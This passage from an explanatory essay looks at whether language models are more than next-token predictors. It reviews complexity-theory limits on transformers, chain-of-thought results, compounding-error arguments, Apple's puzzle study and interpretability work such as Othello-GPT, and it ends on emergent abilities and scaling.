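The altered bacteria show the same thing. In some of Leon's strains, the active gene greatly delayed growth after each transfer, yet the cells kept using it. Cells that calculated their reproductive success would have switched it off. Biologists say that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness, meaning that mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce keep running whether or not they help now. Scott Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using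 a brain that evolved because it helped people reproduce.

The goal that shaped a system can therefore differ from what the system computes, and people who commit the redescription fallacy overlook this difference.

Alexander's 2026 essay develops the point by separating levels of optimisation. He thinks that people who call a chatbot "just a next-token predictor" are mixing up these levels:

| Level | In a person | In a language model |
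|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | A company, which wants profit |
| How the learner learns | By predicting the next sensory input | By predicting the next token |
| What it learns | Facts about tigers, or how to carry the one in addition | Its own knowledge and methods |
| How the hardware does this | Strange patterns of activity in neurons | Strange patterns in the network's numbers |

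A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But someone doing a sum isn't thinking about the teacher's next word, or about reproducing. Alexander says calling a chatbot just a next-token predictor is like calling people "just survival-and-reproduction machines".

He admits that this comparison is slightly off. Reproduction belongs in the first row of the table and next-token prediction in the second, so the human counterpart of token prediction is predicting sensory input. He uses reproduction anyway because more people know about evolution than about predictive coding.

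The mismatched version is also safer in one respect, because it doesn't depend on predictive coding being right. The claim that evolution favours reproduction is much better established, and one clear case of a process that differs from its product is enough to show that we can't simply infer one from the other.

Alexander goes further and says that AI isn't a predictor on the levels where people aren't. This doesn't follow from the table, because the third row could contain a good method of addition or a large store of memorised sums. He supports the claim with a study of how a language model places line breaks, which is the kind of evidence it needs. He accepts that people and AI systems will use different algorithms, and that some of the differences may matter.

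### Where training differs from evolution

Lenski's programs changed by random mutation, and most mutations were harmful or made no difference. A language model's training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, w is the weight and η sets the size of the step. If increasing the weight would increase the loss, the derivative ∂L/∂w is positive and the weight goes down. The training program does this for all the weights together, in a single network that has no offspring and no rivals. It doesn't depend on lucky mutations. But small steps that reduce the loss would not normally include anything like the disastrous mutation that came just before EQU.

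This makes evolution a poor guide to which abilities training will produce, or how quickly. It weakens the distinction between process and product less, because that distinction depends on something evolution and training share. Lenski's reward depended only on the 32 bits a program output, so any method that got them right earned the same speed. The loss in pretraining likewise depends only on the probabilities the network outputs.

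Unlike early life, a language model learns from text in which people have already worked out arithmetic, law and chemistry, often step by step. Training on text also rewards partial success, because a model lowers its loss by learning spelling, then lowers it further by learning grammar or facts. In this respect, training is more like the environment that rewarded all nine functions than the one that rewarded only EQU. This makes it more plausible that training could build complex abilities.

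But a library also makes copying possible. Lenski's programs had no example of EQU to imitate, so a population that performed it must have evolved a way to compute it. When a chatbot solves a well-known problem, the solution may have been in its training data, and the comparison with evolution doesn't help us tell whether the chatbot worked out the solution or copied it.

The comparison is weakest when people use it to predict intelligence. Brains show that a simple process can produce intelligence, but most evolving lineages, including bacteria after billions of years, never came close. Selection preserves only abilities that help organisms survive or reproduce in a particular environment. It can also remove abilities, as when the bacteria in Lenski's flasks lost the ability to use ribose. People naturally think of evolution as leading to minds, because only a lineage that developed minds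 could ask where evolution leads.

Predicting human writing probably rewards reasoning far more often than living in a flask of glucose does. But we can't infer how often training actually produces reasoning from the fact that one lineage of apes evolved it. Even in Lenski's best environment, 27 of the 50 populations never evolved EQU, and researchers could only tell which ones had by examining the programs.

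## Limits inferred from a language model's design

A system's design alone is sometimes enough to establish that it can't do something. For example, a calculator with an eight-digit display can't show all the digits of a nine-digit number at once, however it is programmed. Millière and Buckner, who named the redescription fallacy, accept that some arguments of this kind also work for language models, and they give an example from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. These arguments are the best support for the deflationary view because they prove that a specific task requires more than a specific feature of the design, such as the number of layers, allows.

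### One pass through the layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, which makes training fast. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) studies how this design limits a transformer that reads n tokens and answers immediately. It assumes that the transformer calculates with numbers of roughly log n bits, so its precision grows slowly with the length of the input.

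They proved that a simple kind of circuit can compute everything such a transformer can. The circuit is made of threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, n, but no faster than a fixed power of n, and the longest path through the circuit must stay the same length. The problems these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

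TC⁰ includes some fairly demanding problems. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists sorting and whole-number multiplication and division among them. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect a model to fail at 7,919 × 6,841.

Tracking the order of five objects as someone rearranges them probably lies outside TC⁰. For example, the input could be a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last cup to the front", and the task is to decide whether the cups end up in their original order. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a very simple machine that stores the current order can handle a list of any length. But each instruction acts on the result of the one before, and a circuit of fixed depth apparently can't handle lists of any length. This limit depends on the conjecture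 that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but it was still unproved in August 2026, when *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveyed the field.

The theorem is also about lists that grow without limit. Two instructions in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so combining 1,000 instructions in pairs leaves 500, then 250, and only one after about ten rounds. A million instructions take about 20 rounds. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) use this kind of pairing to show that one pass is enough if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If each round takes up to five layers, a model with 100 layers has enough for a million instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their result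 does not rule out success on short inputs.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that needs no unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of lookups, in which each answer determines what to look up next. For every fixed number of layers L, some chain is too long for a transformer of modest width, although one more layer would be enough. The proof applies when

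H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each and p the bits of precision. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16 bits, the left side is 65,536. For a model with only ten layers, n would then have to be about 10 to the power of five trillion. The true limit may well come much sooner, but this proof doesn't show where.

Trained models can also fail at problems well within these limits. Strobl and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which transformers failed to learn whether a string of 2 to 50 digits contains an odd number of 1s. That problem is in TC⁰, and in 2022 other researchers designed a transformer that solves it. So the theorems rule some things out, but they are little help in predicting what a particular model can do.

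### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Chatbots do exactly that, since each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Asked about the cups, a chatbot can write down the order after every instruction:

```
start                     A B C D E
swap the first two        B A C D E
move the last to front    E B A C D
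swap the first and last   D B A C E
```

When a language model writes out its intermediate steps, which researchers call chain of thought, each new line depends only on the line before and the next instruction, so the model can easily compute it in a single pass. The text serves as a memory, and the total amount of computation grows with the number of tokens written.

How much it helps depends on how many steps the model may take. The table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and from Kolaitis and Sengupta:

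| Steps before answering an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time limited by a power of n |
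| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve, which still excludes the halting problem |

The positive results in this table assume idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction assumes that each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and gives none to the others. It also slightly changes how the network rescales its numbers, and lets their precision grow with the length of the text. Real models spread at least a little attention over every token and round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits.

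Brösamle and Eckstein closed much of this gap by using ordinary attention and rounding, and letting the network's depth and width grow slowly instead. In their construction, a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, showed that the limit on a single pass holds even at precision far beyond anything practical.

Proving that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the text passed a certain length. Making the models that kept all their notes larger helped, but increasing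 numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

The number of steps remains a real limit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) covers a simplified design in which each attention head picks out a single token. In that design, multiplying two numbers, finding a median or checking whether a route connects two points takes a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. More generally, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget of r(n) steps, with r(n) at least n,

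CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve in r(n) steps, up to a constant factor. Since ε can be any positive number, there are problems that transformers can solve with n²·¹ steps but not with n². Computer scientists have known since 1965 that ordinary computers have a similar limit, so it isn't a special weakness of language models.

### The compounding-error formula

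Other arguments look like proofs but depend on doubtful assumptions. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, P is about 0.00004. LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but he thought only a different design could remove the problem. He repeated his conclusion at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

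Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: every token is equally likely to be wrong, the errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. A success rate measured at one answer length can't test these assumptions, because some value of e, the per-token error rate, will always fit it. If 90% of 1,000-token answers are right, e must be about 0.0001. The formula then predicts success rates of 81% for 2,000 tokens and 35% for 10,000, which researchers can check.

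The assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong is probably false. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that grammar and context largely determine most tokens, so errors concentrate in a few key ones. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are always right, the whole answer is correct about 60% of the time. But if longer answers contain more key tokens, accuracy still declines with length, only more slowly.

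Correcting errors makes a bigger difference. Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, but once wrong has a 10% chance at each step of getting back on course. Over a long run it is on course 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) of the time, or 91%, and this figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a new version of the decline with length, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable if a machine carries out each instruction as the model writes it, but poor if the model works through a problem in draft and then gives only its final answer.

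### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write long chains of thought. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. According to the summary in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate quickly fell to zero. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help, and near the point where they failed, the models began to write less instead of more. Many readers took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

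Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later described the paper as a joke that got out of hand. It contained mistakes, but two of its points are important. One is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple scored every attempt at these versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model easily solved crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions.

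Lawsen also argued that some of the required answers were too long for the token limit. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote correct ones.

The output limit doesn't explain every failure. Seven disks need only 127 moves, or about 1,300 tokens. In the repeated tests, Gemini still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers split the task into stages. The compounding formula may explain part of this. With a 1% chance of error per move, a model would solve seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse. Compounding errors can't be the full explanation,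 because one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing.

Meyerson and colleagues then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small language model, which saw only the current position. For every move they collected answers until one was ahead by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

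1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of a perfect run is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. Requiring the chosen move to lead by three votes raises that chance to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. This calculation still assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't recover from a wrong move, but the forecast is reversed because the system checks each move before making it.

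Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance what counted as a step, so their result is good evidence that a system built from language models can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can devise one.

### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues examine the limits of training by imagining an engineer who can sample as much human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She needs a program that does at least slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might in new situations. They prove, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no efficient method can guarantee such a program. They conclude that nobody will build human-like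 AI this way in practice.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method works for every possible source of behaviour, including those that are hardest to learn. Human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to specify that structure and show that learning human behaviour is still intractable.

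Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the conclusion as stated, though it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is easy. The history of neural networks also supports the objection. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit network is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights.

### Predictions and outcomes

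If errors compounded as LeCun's formula implies, language models should be nearly useless for long, exacting work. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Mathematics provides a stricter test, because one false step can ruin a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem. In October 2026, AI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991. In the same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported that AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and that human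 experts had already worked through the proof.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day. Nobody has a readable version yet. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

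If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an unfixable error, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would have been about one in 24 million. But Lean made errors fixable, because it rejects a faulty step and the author can try again. Alpöge also guided the search, though he credits Claude with a crucial idea late in the argument. So the proof refutes the forecast that systems built on language models can't produce long, correct work, but it doesn't show that a model could write such a proof in one attempt without a checker.

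This also doesn't contradict any of the theorems about transformers. Those theorems concern methods that must work on every input of a certain type, while the Riemann hypothesis is a single problem, and Claude had many passes to work on it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that the limit on a single pass might be an inherent weakness of building ever larger models. Developers have largely overcome that limit by training models to write more before they answer.

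| Claimed limit | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A transformer can't follow five cups through a list of any length | True of a single pass, if the conjecture about TC⁰ is right. Written steps remove it |
| Any fixed budget of steps leaves some problems out of reach | Still holds, as it does for every computer |
| Long answers are almost certain to contain a fatal error | Refuted for systems that check and correct their work |
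| Models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi with many disks | True of some 2025 models writing out every move in one answer. Voting or writing a program removes it |
| No efficient method can learn human-like behaviour | Unproven for the behaviour of actual people |

### What a claimed limit should specify

A claim that language models can't do something should name the task, the resources allowed and the whole system, including any tools and repeated attempts. "Language models can't multiply 20-digit numbers" names only the task. It might refer to a model that must answer at once, one that may write out its working, or one that can run a calculator program and check the result. A proof or experiment about the first gives no reason to expect the other two to fail, and most people who use a chatbot for arithmetic can choose which one they get.

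## What training builds inside a language model

Suppose two networks correctly answer every addition problem you try. One has stored the answers in something like a table, and the other has a method of adding. They may share a design, a training goal and a perfect score, but their answers will differ on problems that aren't in the table.

One can tell them apart by looking inside the model. This is a third view of language models, alongside the deflationary view and the view that only behaviour counts. Krakauer and colleagues hold a strict version of it.

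### A stricter use of "emergence"

AI researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow, or if nobody trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues think that neither is enough. They would keep the word for cases where a network succeeds at a task and has also formed new summary variables that do the work. Someone who knew these variables could predict what the network will do without following its individual weights. They list five conditions, and expect a case of emergence to meet at least some of them:

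- **Scaling:** adding more components of the same sort produces a new organisation, which has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the organisation changes abruptly, as when water freezes.
- **Compression:** the system itself uses a compressed representation of its data.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements and builds everything else from them.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that come from one task also work on others.

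Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complexity. In a "knowledge-out" system, such as a crystal, complex behaviour results from many similar parts following simple rules. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, it results from a rich environment shaping the parts one by one. A new skill in a language model might just be the result of more such shaping. They conclude that outward behaviour can never establish emergence in a knowledge-in system, and that doing so requires finding the summary variables inside it.

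### A network that adds by rotating

The clearest example of such variables is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 "modulo 113", which means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. So 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems.

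At first the network memorised. It soon got all the training problems right and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to solve nearly all the problems it had never seen. The researchers worked out its method from the weights, and it resembles adding hours on a clock face:

1. The network places each number on a circle. On one of its circles, the number a has the angle 14 × a × 360°/113. Leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°.
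2. It adds the angles, which gives 210.3°. It does this with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. The number 37 is also at 210.3°, so the gap is zero and 37 scores 1, the highest possible.

One circle isn't enough, because 45 is at 207.1° and scores 0.998, almost as much as 37, which scores 1. The network uses five circles, with multipliers of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4.

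Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these five circles by deleting parts of its calculation. Deleting any one of the circles made the loss much higher. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the calculation had been making the network's predictions worse.

The researchers could also watch the method develop. The circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while performance on unseen problems hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the scores would have thought the network was still memorising. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

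This network meets several of Krakauer and colleagues' conditions, since it uses a compressed representation built from a few elements and improves abruptly. But the task is tiny, and analyzing the network took a lot of manual work. Other networks may also add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a different mechanism for the same sums.

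### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of the squares played, such as C5 or D6, without the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

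The game has far too many possible sequences of moves to memorise. As a further check, the researchers trained the network on games that left out one of the four opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. The network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then looked for the board with a probe, a small program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty. A simple probe got more than 20% of the squares wrong, hardly better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A more complex one got 1.7% wrong.

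Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probe had failed because Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A simple probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of the squares correctly.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), you are playing Othello and hear calls from outside the window that are nearly always legal next moves. You go out and find two kinds of seeds laid out exactly like your board. You could test whether the caller relies on the seeds by moving one and listening for a change in the calls.

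Li and colleagues did the equivalent, called an intervention. They altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 boards that cannot occur in a legal game, the intervention reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.59 to 0.06.

Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that this representation causes the predictions. That seems too harsh, because the network had not encountered these boards before, and its predictions still matched the edits almost perfectly. The board representation isn't the whole explanation, however. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board state. With so few empty squares left, simpler clues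 may be enough to identify the legal moves.

### Planning a rhyme and ending a line

Both of these networks do only one thing. In 2025, Anthropic used similar methods on Claude, a full-sized language model, to see how it writes rhyming verse. After a first line that ended with "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that "rabbit" was already active inside the model before it began the second line. They had guessed that it would write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

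One of the researchers gives a smaller example in a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model must already have settled on a word that starts with a vowel. Training a model to predict the next token therefore rewards some anticipation of later tokens, so a model that "only predicts the next word" may still look further ahead.

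The 2025 study of line breaks that Scott Alexander cites, also by Anthropic, used text whose lines all have about the same width. A language model reads tokens of varying length, so to predict where a line ends it has to count characters, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. If the lines are 60 characters wide and 55 are already taken, a six-letter word has to go on the next line. The researchers found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. Attention rotates this curve so that it lines up with a similar curve for the width when the line is nearly full. Nobody designed this method, which uses rotation rather like the network that learned to add.

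### Many small rules

The way Othello-GPT computes its internal board looks less tidy than the board itself. A person would update the board after each move, but a game can have 60 moves, and Othello-GPT's eight layers are too few to make that many updates one after another in a single pass.

Later work found that the network uses many local rules instead. Under one rule, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and it doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Other rules in later layers correct many of its mistakes. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", and because of it Krakauer and colleagues doubt how compressed the network's picture of the board is.

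*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about how language models do sums. It classifies individual neurons by the patterns of digits and ranges of numbers they respond to. For 37 + 48, for example, one rule might favour answers from 80 to 89 and another answers that end in 5. Each rule allows many wrong answers, but only 85 satisfies both.

These findings are consistent with the results of the interventions on Othello-GPT. The interventions show that the network uses a representation of the board, while the local rules concern how it builds that representation. Many local rules can together produce an accurate representation. A bag of heuristics can also be reliable, since this one produces an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. Its weakness is more likely to be in rare positions that no combination of rules covers, a problem that a short general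 method would not have.

### Good predictions and bad maps

A high rate of legal moves can also be very weak evidence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the grid, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

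Vafa and colleagues therefore used stricter tests on transformers trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. All the networks proposed legal turns nearly 100% of the time. Two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but even the best network often failed to treat them alike. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

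The networks also gave worse directions after detours. A network trained on shortest routes produced valid directions for 99% of trips, but when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, that share fell to 69%.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) offers a different explanation for the network trained on random routes, which had produced that strange map. The researchers found a very accurate map inside the network. For 99.6% of junctions, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They could also "teleport" the taxi by editing that activity. For 94% of the junctions they tested, the network then usually output the move that led to the destination from the new position.

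The network often lost track of its position on the map. Its representations of thousands of junctions overlap, so when the signal for the right junction is weak, a wrong one can become more active. This happened mostly when the taxi had made many moves and was still far from its destination, which is very rare in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

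So Vafa and colleagues were right that this network was fragile, but they seem to have been wrong about why. Their diagnosis fits the network trained on shortest routes much better, since Beckmann and colleagues could read the position in that network with the same 90% accuracy at only 13% of junctions.

A similar exchange concerns physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

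m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers looked for formulas that would fit the network's predictions in five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them anything like Newton's.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network started training with no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. A network that saw 100 positions came to represent the shape of the ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits, while one that saw only two represented the force, as Newton did.

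The version with ellipses made the better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Newton's law is more useful for new problems, such as a spacecraft that fires its engine and leaves its ellipse. An ellipse is a compact and correct description of an orbit, although Liu and colleagues call the version that uses it a curve-fitter. A network can have organised internal structure and still lack the structure another task needs.

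### Does ability require economy?

Internal evidence can show whether a system uses a general method or memorised cases, which a score on familiar problems can't. It can also show why a system fails, and so where else it is likely to fail. But failing to find something inside a system is much weaker evidence than finding it. Researchers using the simple probe missed Othello-GPT's board because they were looking for black and white, much as the neuroscientists who studied the Atari chip missed its adder.

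Finding structure doesn't settle what a system can do either, since the taxi network had a good internal map and still made navigation errors. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) separates building a representation from using it to make predictions. According to its title, a few worked examples in the prompt can lead a model to use the representation.

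Krakauer and colleagues add a requirement of economy. They grant that language models may have emergent capabilities, but they reserve the word "intelligence" for solving many kinds of problem efficiently with a few ideas that are easy to adapt, which they sum up as "less is more". Their example is the inverse-square law, which physicists have reused for gravity, electric charge, light and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods, but it can't draw an analogy between them or modify one to do a new job, so they call it capable but not intelligent.

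They also concede that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative that does the same job, and that some problems may need brute force. So their demand for economy is mainly about what deserves to be called intelligence, since a system that solves a problem clumsily has still solved it.

Compactness does matter to ability in one respect, because some tables are too large to store. A complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, which a network can easily store. A table for multiplying pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries. Any system that reliably multiplies such numbers must therefore use something much more compact than a table, although it could be a thousand awkward rules instead of one neat method.

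The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with this account. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed before November 2026, so Claude can't have copied its proof with Levent Alpöge from training data. The proof is strong evidence of ability, however the model produced it, but weaker evidence of intelligence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. At 17 million lines, it is hardly an example of "less is more", and they could reasonably attribute much of it to brute force. But Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial idea, which suggests that brute force wasn't all of it. The proof can't settle the question, because it contains the steps of the argument but not how Claude found them.

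But part of what they mean by intelligence is itself an ability, which researchers can test without examining the network's internals. Researchers could check whether a system that has used an idea in one proof can adapt it, with small changes, to a problem in another field.

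## Whether small models and single agents foretell larger systems

Researchers can only look inside a network that already exists, but developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They therefore train much smaller versions first. People who plan to run hundreds of AI agents together (language models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps) often start by testing one. Both practices rely on a small system to predict how a larger one will behave. The title of Anderson's paper, "More Is Different", is a warning against assuming that it can.

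### Smooth loss and sudden skills

What developers forecast best is the loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common formula, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A / p^a + B / d^b

Here p is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and d is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers fit the other five numbers to small models and then extrapolate to larger ones. If a is 0.3, the second term halves when the number of parameters grows tenfold.

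A forecast of the loss doesn't specify which problems the model will solve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. This is the looser use of the word that Krakauer and colleagues reject. Three-digit addition became a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracies on this task of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Wei listed 137 emergent abilities.

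People have also misjudged why smaller models fail. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the major changes they had proposed.

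### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a less dramatic explanation for most of the jumps. An addition problem normally earns a mark only if every digit is right. As in LeCun's compounding-error formula, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability pᴸ if each token is right with probability p. For ten tokens:

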